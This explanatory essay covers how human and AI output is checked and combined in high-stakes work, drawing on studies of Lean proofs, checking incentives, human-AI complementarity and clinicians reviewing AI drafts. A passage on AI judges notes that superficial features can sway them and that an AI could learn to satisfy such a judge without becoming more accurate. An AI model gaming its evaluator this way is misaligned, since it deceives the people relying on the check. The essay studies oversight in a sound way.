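Mathematics shows how much difference an easy check can make. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A mathematician may need days to read one such paper closely. Mathematics already had what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every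 result.

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. Lean uses a small core program to accept or reject proofs. Its chief architect, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026) that anyone can export a proof and check it independently.

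OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, and Lean would not have accepted a step that depended on the wrong sign. But three withdrawals with one cause, among roughly 400 papers without Lean code, are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the others.

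Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the Lean version also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

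Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

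Comparing the statements is usually quick for an expert, but it can become a large job. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the same writer's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

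Somebody also has to write the Lean version, but AI has made this much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. 55% of OpenAI's papers arrived without Lean code, but this problem may be temporary.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal accepts results that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He does not think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. This matters if the purpose of the check is to understand the result, and Lean does little to reduce the work that takes. A pharmacist checking a dose only needs to know that it is right, so a reliable authority is good enough.

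### The break-even rule

Few high-stakes jobs have anything like Lean, so most checks cost a meaningful amount and miss some errors. Without a check, the expected loss per case is *e* × *H*, where *e* is the AI's error rate and *H* the harm from an uncaught error. With one, it is the verification cost *V* plus the expected harm from the earlier formula, with *c* as the catch rate and *R* as the cost of putting a caught error right:

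*V* + *e* × [(1 − *c*) × *H* + *c* × *R*]

The check pays when this is smaller than *e* × *H*, which means that *e* × *c* × (*H* − *R*) > *V*. If putting an error right costs little compared with the harm, the rule becomes

*e* × *c* × *H* > *V*

Suppose an AI drafts medication orders in a hospital and a pharmacist can check them. An error that reaches a patient does harm worth 1,000 on average, in whatever unit the hospital uses, and each check costs 5. Correcting an error takes only a phone call, so its cost, *R*, is small enough to ignore.

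| Orders and checker | Error rate | Catch rate | Harm prevented per order | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders, alert checker | 2% | 70% | 14 | Yes |
| All orders, alert checker, better AI | 0.5% | 70% | 3.5 | No |
| Flagged tenth of the better AI's orders | 3% | 70% | 21 | Yes |
| The other nine tenths | 0.22% | 70% | 1.6 | No |
| All orders, tired checker, original AI | 2% | 20% | 4 | No |

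When the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the pharmacist does the same work for a quarter of the benefit. Even a perfect checker would only break even at that rate. If the check were dropped, five wrong orders in every thousand would reach patients, compared with six when an alert pharmacist checked the original AI.

A flag improves on both policies. Suppose a warning sign, such as an unusual dose, picks out a tenth of the better AI's orders, and these contain 60% of its errors. The flagged orders then have an error rate of 3%. For every 1,000 orders, the three policies compare as follows.

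| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors reaching patients | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 5,000 | 1.5 | 6,500 |
| Check nothing | 0 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Check flagged orders | 500 | 2.9 | 3,400 |

Checking only flagged orders has the lowest total loss, but it lets through nearly twice as many errors as checking everything, which a hospital may reasonably refuse to accept. Checking the unflagged orders would cost 4,500 and prevent harm worth 1,400. The break-even rule does not settle the question for a hospital that follows the ALARP principle, because a cost of about three times the benefit may or may not be "grossly disproportionate".

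The hospital should also use different harm figures for different drugs. If an insulin error did harm worth 10,000, checking insulin orders would prevent harm worth 35 per order even at an error rate of 0.5%, and would clearly be worthwhile. Flagging should therefore depend on how dangerous an error would be as well as how likely it is.

The tired checker's catch rate is below the 25% needed to break even, but checking is still worthwhile if the pharmacist is rested. A rested pharmacist prevents harm worth 14 per order at a cost of 5, so the hospital could spend up to 9 more per order on finding one.

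The rule leaves out the harm done when the checker wrongly stops a correct order. If she stopped 1% of correct orders and each delay did harm worth 50, that would add about 0.5 to the cost of every check. This hardly matters here, but it could make checking not worthwhile for a system that is rarely wrong.

The hospital also has to check some output to find out the error rate. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper way to test whether an error rate is at an acceptable level or at a specified higher one. Each case goes to an AI judge, a person, or the AI judge and then a person if the AI's report leaves enough doubt. Testing stops once the evidence is strong enough. In numerical experiments that varied the price of human review, the method cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. However, it treats the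 human verdict as the truth, which would be unsafe with a checker who misses 30% of errors, let alone 80%.

### A worker who decides how much to check

The break-even rule assumes that the person who does the checking also suffers the harm from missed errors. In practice, a worker often does the checking while most of the harm falls on other people. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models what a rational worker does in this position.

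The worker chooses *d*, the probability that she gives a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort she puts into checking its output. Both run from 0 to 1. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Let *p*_w be her chance of getting a task right, *p*_a the AI's chance, and *φ*(*s*) the catch rate at effort *s*. The chance of success is then

*p*(*d*, *s*) = (1 − *d*) × *p*_w + *d* × *p*_a + *d* × (1 − *p*_a) × *φ*(*s*) × *p*_w

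The success rate counts the tasks a worker does successfully herself, the tasks the AI gets right, and the AI errors she catches and corrects. In the paper's main example, she is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If she delegates everything and catches half the errors, the success rate is 78%, higher than either would achieve alone. She has to catch at least 38% of the errors to match her unaided success rate.

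Checking has diminishing returns because the checker finds the obvious errors first. For the most skilled checker in the example, half the maximum effort catches 50% of the errors, and the maximum effort catches only 67%. Huang and colleagues also assume that each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last.

As in the earlier division, her costs come from doing the tasks she keeps, checking the ones she delegates, and correcting the errors she finds by redoing the task. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. The institution bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. The table applies these illustrative values to a poor checker, who catches only 23% of errors at full effort. The cost to her is 2.5 for doing a task herself and 1 for a full check.

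| Way of working | Success rate | Payoff to the worker | Payoff to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates with a full check | 71% | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The worker and the institution rank the options in opposite order. A full check would take more effort than the extra successes are worth to her, although they are worth a good deal to the institution. She can therefore stop checking without being lazy or mistaken about the AI. An institution that sees only her output, and not how she produced it, may take some time to learn that she has stopped.

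### Sudden switches

In the model, this worker does every task by hand as long as doing a task herself costs her less than 1.4. Above 1.4, she delegates every task without checking, and her success rate drops from 75% to 65%. She switches all at once because her payoff is linear in *d*. If delegating one task makes her better off, delegating the next one does too, so she has no reason to stop halfway.

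Skill at checking can produce a similar switch, from doing everything by hand to delegating everything to AI with substantial checking. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows as the worker relies more on AI, some workers delegated only part of their tasks and the change became smoother, but some still delegated more than was good for the institution.

A better AI can therefore lead to worse results. For example, a worker who is poor at checking, and for whom doing a task takes 1 unit of effort, works by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, she delegates everything without checking, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Getting better at checking can also make results worse. A worker whose tasks take 1.25 units of effort each begins to delegate once she can catch about 22% of the errors at an effort she finds worthwhile, but she would need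 to catch 38% to match her own work.

Both results depend on the AI being less accurate than the worker. Once the AI is at least as accurate, delegating to it without a check is better for the institution than having her do the work by hand. She may still check less than the institution would like, but introducing AI will not have left the institution worse off.

An institution that can observe checking can pay workers for it. Huang and colleagues show that a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort leads more workers to check and makes harmful delegation less common. That reward would do little for the worker in the table, who would put in only about 8% of full effort. She would check fully only if the reward covered about half the cost of a full check, which would still be worthwhile for the institution compared with no check. But paying for time spent checking may buy only more time, so the institution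 should also measure how many errors the checks catch.

### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, all tasks are equally difficult, the worker knows how accurate the AI is, and there is only one kind of error. Huang and colleagues relax several of these assumptions. Workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate more, which increases the institution's losses. Workers can also be forced to delegate because they lack the time to do the task by hand or check the AI's output properly. This plausibly describes an overloaded hospital department.

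The model omits other things that matter in high-stakes work. In the model, the checker never rejects a correct output, doesn't tire as a shift goes on, and isn't influenced by the AI's wrong answer when she redoes a task. The institution doesn't learn from experience, for example by noticing the drop in quality and changing its rules. The model is useful because it shows that incentives alone can lead to poor checking, but it can't be used to estimate how many of an institution's workers have stopped checking.

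### One clinician's checking time

Huang and colleagues also apply the model to a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The data come from Collab-CXR, which covers 33 clinicians and 324 patient cases, with at least two weeks between the two kinds of session. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions, so the success rates are low.

| | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI |
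|---|---|---|---|
| Correct readings, out of 38 | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| Average time per case (probably in seconds) | 172.5 | negligible | 116.8 |

The AI reduced the clinician's time by about a third. Accuracy fell slightly, but the difference was two cases out of 38 and could easily be chance. Using their formulas, Huang and colleagues estimate that checking took 106.7 of the 116.8 units of time and caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. On these figures, a check took 62% as long as reading the X-ray from scratch, and the clinician had to check about 17 cases to catch one error. Those 17 checks took as long as reading roughly ten cases without AI.

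A check like this would be worthwhile only if an uncaught error did serious harm. But the estimate comes from one person, and it assumes the clinician used the AI's answer as a draft to check. A clinician who read the image first and then glanced at the AI's answer would have spent the time differently.

### Can AI check AI?

An AI checker may cost so little that even a poor one is worth having. In the medication example, at an error rate of 0.5%, a check that cost 0.1 instead of 5 would be worthwhile if it caught one error in fifty. It could also flag orders for the pharmacist to look at.

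Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, measured the time and cost of several ways for language models to check an output. A model can criticise and revise its own answer, or a stronger model can do so. The system can also generate several answers and take the majority, ask another model to judge between them, or have models debate. These methods took up to 28.9 times as long as producing the output unchecked, and cost up to 53.2 times as much. Increases that large could make a service that answers millions of simple questions unworkable. For a medication order, 53 times a fraction of a penny is still far less than the cost of a pharmacist's time.

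More seriously, an AI checker may catch few of the errors that matter. A model that checks its own order is likely to misread an ambiguous note the same way twice, and a different model helps only if the two tend to err on different cases. No model can catch an error that depends on a fact missing from its input, such as an allergy the patient mentioned to a nurse but nobody wrote down.

Irrelevant features of an output can also sway AI judges. Ham and colleagues cite a benchmark of 26 AI judges of computer code, in which renamed variables, misleading comments and reordered answers could affect the verdict. In another study they cite, apologetic or wordy phrasing substantially changed the verdicts of models that judge content safety. An AI that learns to satisfy such a judge could become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

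Ro and colleagues found that expensive checking methods sometimes did no better than cheap ones, and that excessive checking could lower accuracy by introducing conflicting judgements. A checker that revises outputs can make correct ones wrong, so an organisation should count the errors the checker introduces as well as those it catches.

For tasks with many steps, Ro and colleagues propose checking only where an error would do the most damage. They introduced faults into more than 100 AI workflows to see how the final results changed. Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were the next most damaging, since a misunderstanding there can affect everything that follows. Their system concentrates its checks on such steps and chooses a method for each one. Workflows with these checks were on average 18.3% more accurate than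 the same workflows without them, and the checks cost 26% less than those of a competing search-based method.

The system also saves time by starting the next step before the check finishes, and goes back if the check finds a serious problem. This works for text and code, which a computer can discard, but it would be unacceptable for a drug that a nurse might give the patient before the check finishes.

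AI is most useful in checking when it produces evidence that something simpler can test. When an AI writes a Lean proof, Lean's core accepts or rejects it without relying on any AI. Hospitals and law firms can apply part of this idea by requiring an AI to attach the exact passage from the patient's record or the court ruling that supports each statement. Ordinary software can then confirm that the passage exists, and a person can read a few lines instead of the whole document. The reader would still have to look elsewhere for anything the AI left out.

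## When a person and an AI together err less than either alone

A doctor who checks an AI's output can catch many of its errors and still do worse than the AI would have done alone, because she may also overrule it when it is right. Complementarity means that the combined system is more accurate than the person alone and than the AI alone. With *L* for the average loss from errors, it requires

*L*(together) < min(*L*(person), *L*(AI))

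A weaker result, human augmentation, requires only that the person do better with the AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with two tasks from one study that used the same design for both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
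| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People improved by 14 points on the hotel reviews when they had the AI's help. This would look like a success if they were compared only with unaided people, but a travel website would remove more fakes by letting the AI decide alone. People and the AI achieved complementarity only on the bird task.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity is a limited test. A team that is right 40% of the time passes if neither member alone is right more than 35% of the time. A team also passes if it gets just one more answer in a thousand right than its better member, even if working together doubles the time each case takes. And nobody can tell whether a team has passed until the true answers are known, so the test cannot help a doctor decide whether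 to trust the AI about the patient in front of her.

### Two readers who miss the same cases

If two readers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the diseased cases, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

where *ρ* is the error correlation. It is 0 if the errors are independent and, for equally good readers, 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. When each reader misses 10%, the formula becomes 1% + *ρ* × 9%. Both miss 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. Half of the benefit of the second reader has gone.

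Whether a second reader reduces errors also depends on the rule for combining the two judgements. The earlier example of a doctor and an AI examining moles assumed that their errors were independent. The table extends that example to 10,000 moles, 1,000 of them cancerous, and adds a version in which the correlation between their errors is 0.5 for both misses and false alarms.

| Who decides | Missed cancers | Unnecessary biopsies | All errors |
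|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or AI alone | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Either one flags it, independent errors | 10 | 1,710 | 1,720 |
| Either one flags it, correlation 0.5 | 55 | 1,305 | 1,360 |
| Both must flag it, independent errors | 190 | 90 | 280 |
| Both must flag it, correlation 0.5 | 145 | 495 | 640 |

When either the person or the AI can order a biopsy, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors halves both the extra cancers found and the extra unnecessary biopsies, so the ratio stays at nine biopsies for each extra cancer found.

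When all errors count equally, only the "both must flag it" rule achieves complementarity, but it misses far more cancers than the doctor alone. The definition still applies when errors are weighted by harm, and the "either" rule then achieves complementarity if a missed cancer is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, and flags from both mean an 83.1% chance if their errors are independent. But if the correlation were 0.5, the AI would flag about half of the healthy patients whom the doctor flagged, and two flags would mean a chance of only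 about 11%. A doctor who assumed independence and treated every patient with two flags would then treat eight or nine healthy patients for every sick one.

Measured correlations between human and AI errors vary widely. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events, but 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 may be partly due to the questions themselves, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

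Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI models err differently from people, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation between the models' errors and people's. The correlation matters because people seldom know exactly how good an AI is at a new task. In Byun and Wilder's model, someone who does know can benefit from any new information the AI provides, while someone who doesn't can still be sure of benefiting if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with their own. The more positive the correlation, the better the AI must be, or the worse the person's own judgement, for relying on it to be safe.

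### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Positive values mean the combination did better.

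| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With the better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| With the better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| With the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| With the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

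On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, showed losses. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives the examples of classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases. Creation tasks, such as summarising social media posts or producing new images, showed an average gain, but it rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

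Results differed most between experiments in which people were better than the AI and those in which they were worse. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That would explain why people with the same kind of AI help did better than either alone with birds, but worse than the AI alone with hotel reviews. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

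Comparing a human–AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone is slightly unfair to the combination. Researchers pick the better one after seeing the scores, which luck may have affected, while an organisation has to choose beforehand. This probably explains only a small part of the combinations' shortfall, and it can't explain why they did so much worse where the AI outperformed the human.

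### Do the results hold for newer AI?

Most of these experiments used AI that classified images or predicted outcomes, and the newest are more than three years old. The results showed early signs of change. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. By October 2026 the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first review. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments).

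Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI alone, so most of this research can show that people do better with AI than without it, but not that the two together do better than either alone. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which lag behind the latest models. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

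The strongest contrary evidence comes from conversations with language models. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o 71% and a small Llama model 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with the Llama model by 16, even though that model was much less accurate than they were. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

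Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. People with advice did worse than people without it on every question that the AI got wrong. They gained only where the AI was right, and realised 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whom to believe. Conversation may therefore make complementarity easier, because a person can question an answer that seems odd. But the two datasets used different tasks, people and AI systems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation, and neither dataset involved high-stakes work.

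### When disagreements go the right way

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives an exact condition for complementarity. It describes each case with three digits, one each for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. In a 101 case, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right.

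Suppose that the final decision never departs from an answer on which both parties agree. The final decision then differs from the AI's answer only when the person's answer prevails over it. This gains a correct decision in every 101 case and loses one in every 010 case. The final decision differs from the person's answer only when the AI's prevails, which gains a correct decision in every 011 case and loses one in every 100 case. Therefore

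accuracy together − accuracy of the AI = Pr(101) − Pr(010)

accuracy together − accuracy of the person = Pr(011) − Pr(100)

Complementarity holds exactly when both differences are positive. This means that the person must be right more often than not when the final decision sides with them against the AI, and the same must be true of the AI when the decision sides with it against the person. This condition follows almost directly from counting errors, so it holds for any person, any AI and any way of reaching the decision.

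To err less than either alone, a person and an AI together must err less than the more accurate of the two. If that is the AI, success depends only on how well the person judges when to overrule it, and if it is the person, only on how well she judges when to defer to the AI.

Campagner and colleagues tested the conditions on seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's and then decided.

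| Study | Clinician | AI | Together | Kept own answer: rightly / wrongly | Switched to AI's: rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
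| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

In the knee study, the radiologists kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed with them. They were right in 202 of those cases and wrong in 238, which left them 36 correct decisions behind the AI. They lost a net ten more by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed. The team therefore did worse than the AI alone, although slightly better than the radiologists alone.

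In the colorectal study, the endoscopists were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they kept their own answer. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 827 times and wrong 540 times. They were right more often than wrong in both cases, and the team beat both the endoscopists alone and the AI alone.

The simple form of the theorem does not strictly apply to the colorectal study, because in 418 of the 10,580 cases the final decision differed from an answer that the person and the AI had both given. Campagner and colleagues also prove a general version, which adds Pr(001) − Pr(110) to both differences. The final decision was right in 245 of those 418 cases and wrong in 173, so they increased the gain.

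Complementarity appeared in only three of the seven studies. Working alone, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI in those three, though only by a point for the X-rays, and less accurate in the other four. Vaccaro and colleagues had found the same pattern in their much larger collection of studies.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four studies without complementarity, clinicians kept their own answer in at least two thirds of the disagreements, and wrongly keeping it was far more common than wrongly giving it up. They fell short of the AI because they overruled it too often. (People can fail in the opposite direction as well, by following a machine's errors.)

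The clinicians also differed in how well they could tell whether the AI was right to disagree with them. When it disagreed, the endoscopists in the colorectal study kept 64% of their right answers but only 23% of their wrong ones. The radiologists in the knee study kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones, so the AI's disagreement had little effect in either case.

This evidence has weaknesses. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and complementarity appeared in only one of them. It appeared in both studies that used a real AI. The spinal X-ray study, which had the largest gain, covered only 288 decisions. The figures for all seven studies count misses and false alarms equally.

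### Why no fixed rule is safe

A fixed rule for settling disagreements between a doctor and an AI, such as believing whoever is more confident, can be less accurate than the worse of the two. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this happens in at least one situation for almost any fixed rule that uses only their probabilities to choose yes or no. The only exceptions are rules that always follow the same party, except where the other is completely certain. The proof assumes that both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the patients given an 80% chance of disease, 80% have it.

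An invented example with 400 patients shows how this can happen.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 80% | 200 |
| 100 | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| 100 | 40% | 80% | 40 |

Suppose a doctor and an AI each assess the same 400 patients, and both are calibrated. The doctor gives 300 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 240 of them are. The doctor gives the other 100 a 40% chance, and 40 of them are ill. The AI's figures are the same, but no patient gets 40% from both. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, each is right about 300 patients. A hospital that always believed the more confident party would follow the 80% estimate whenever the two differed, so it would call everybody ill and be right about only 280. Averaging the estimates gives the same result, because every average is above 50%.

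Someone who had kept records would notice that most patients on whom the two disagree are healthy. If she called patients ill only when both estimates were high, she would classify 320 correctly. Neither the doctor nor the AI can tell from the overall reliability of their own estimates how reliable those estimates are when the other disagrees.

Peng and colleagues describe three ways around the problem. First, one party can make the decisions while the other steps in only when completely certain, to correct obvious errors. Being 95% sure is not enough to guarantee an improvement, because the disagreement itself may be a sign that this case is among the 5% where the party stepping in is wrong. The second way relies on the parties' errors being independent, as majority votes do, but a person's and an AI's errors may not be. Third, the hospital can collect data on both parties' answers and the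 true outcomes, and learn which party to believe in which cases.

The theorem concerns guarantees, not how often simple rules fail in practice. It is also compatible with the gains in the colorectal study, because an endoscopist settling a disagreement can rewatch the video rather than only compare two probabilities.

### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and language models

Combining answers with learned weights can work well when the person and the AI answer separately. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written descriptions of patients and 40,762 responses in which physicians on an online platform gave one or more possible diagnoses. They gave the same descriptions to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

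The team then pooled the answers with a weighted vote. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The team multiplied these points by a weight based on past accuracy, with a separate weight for each model and a single weight shared by all the physicians. It used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and tested them on the rest.

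Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Even so, adding one physician's answer improved the results of every model, and pairing one physician with one model generally did better than either alone. When a model's list left out the right diagnosis, an individual physician had it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When a physician missed the diagnosis, a model had it in 31% to 51% of cases.

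Pooling worked because physicians and models made different errors. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to rank the same wrong diagnosis first than two models that were both wrong. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong answers tend to scatter across many diagnoses, while right answers add up on one. This doesn't happen with a yes-or-no question, because two people who are both wrong must give the same answer.

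The physicians in this study never saw the models' suggestions. The results therefore show that the physicians' and models' separate answers contain complementary information, but not that a physician who reads the AI's list would use it well. The platform's editors also chose cases for their teaching value and may have left out many of the simple ones common in a normal clinic. For these reasons, Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. All five models are now old, and adding a physician already improved the best of them the least.

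### Does complementarity vanish as AI improves?

If adding a person helps the best models least, it may stop helping at all as models improve. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, her errors are independent of the AI's, and she keeps 90% of her right answers when the AI disagrees. The theorem on disagreements gives the largest share of her wrong answers she can keep without her final answers being less accurate than the AI's. The table covers 10,000 cases.

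| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in which she is right | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Wrong answers she can afford to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 900 | 90% |
| 95% | 450 | 950 | 43% |
| 99% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 9 | 999 | 0.8% |

As the AI improves, she has to become much better at recognising her own errors to keep improving on its results. The endoscopists in the colorectal study were about 2.7 times as likely to keep an answer when it was right as when it was wrong. In this example, someone with the same ability would improve on the results of an AI that was 95% accurate, but would worsen the results of one that was more than about 96% accurate.

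The person could still help. An AI with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors in these 10,000 cases, and the person has the right answer in 90 of those 100. Overruling the AI in only those 90 cases would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, which would be very valuable where an error can kill. But the person and the AI disagree in 1,080 cases, and it is difficult to tell in which 90 the person is right.

This assumes that their errors are independent, but a person and an AI that rely on the same evidence will often make the same errors. Amin and colleagues model this by treating what each knows as a set of clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If she combines both sets of clues perfectly, allowing for the overlap, she always does better with the AI than either would alone, however strong the AI becomes. But people tend to count shared evidence twice, as when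 a doctor takes the AI's agreement as confirmation although both relied on the same blood test.

When people make this mistake, they and the AI together err less than either alone only if the AI's strength falls within a certain range. Strength means the total information in the AI's clues relative to that in the person's own clues. The figures below follow from Amin and colleagues' formulas, assuming the person's clues are worth as much as what everyone knew beforehand.

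| Overlap | AI strength at which the two together do best |
|---|---|
| 20% | Up to 3.1 times hers |
| 45% | Up to 1.5 times hers |
| 67% | From 0.7 to 1.1 times hers |
| 75% or more | None |

Above the range, the AI does better without her. If the overlap is more than half, a weak AI is harmful, because it adds little new evidence and she counts the old evidence twice. The model is highly simplified and nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real hospital, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

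The objection is therefore probably right about jobs in which the person and the AI see only the same image. It is weaker where the person has evidence that the AI lacks, such as how a patient looks and moves or what a relative said in the corridor. That advantage can shrink too, if hospitals record those things and give them to the AI. Developers could slow this process by training AI to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues suggest, and hospitals could slow it by showing doctors which parts of the AI's evidence are new to them.

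If complementarity disappears from a task, accuracy alone favours letting the AI decide. Where the law or medical ethics still requires a person to make the decision, the hospital instead needs to know whether that person does better with the AI than without it. The experiments show that, on average, people do better with it.

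## Why people who review AI output miss its errors

A person with the final say over an AI's output can correct only the errors they notice. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that measured how well doctors notice them. A children's emergency department randomly assigned 153 patients to have a discharge document that was either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by a language model for a doctor to correct and sign. Of the 117 cases analysed, 58 had AI drafts. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the patient's record, but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly.

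Doctors therefore caught 82% of the unsupported additions but 27% of the wrong abbreviations. The counts are small, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. A likely reason is that an invented detail clashes with what the doctor remembers about the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation appears where the correct expansion belongs and reads like ordinary medical prose. Omissions are also harder to detect than fabrications, according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*.

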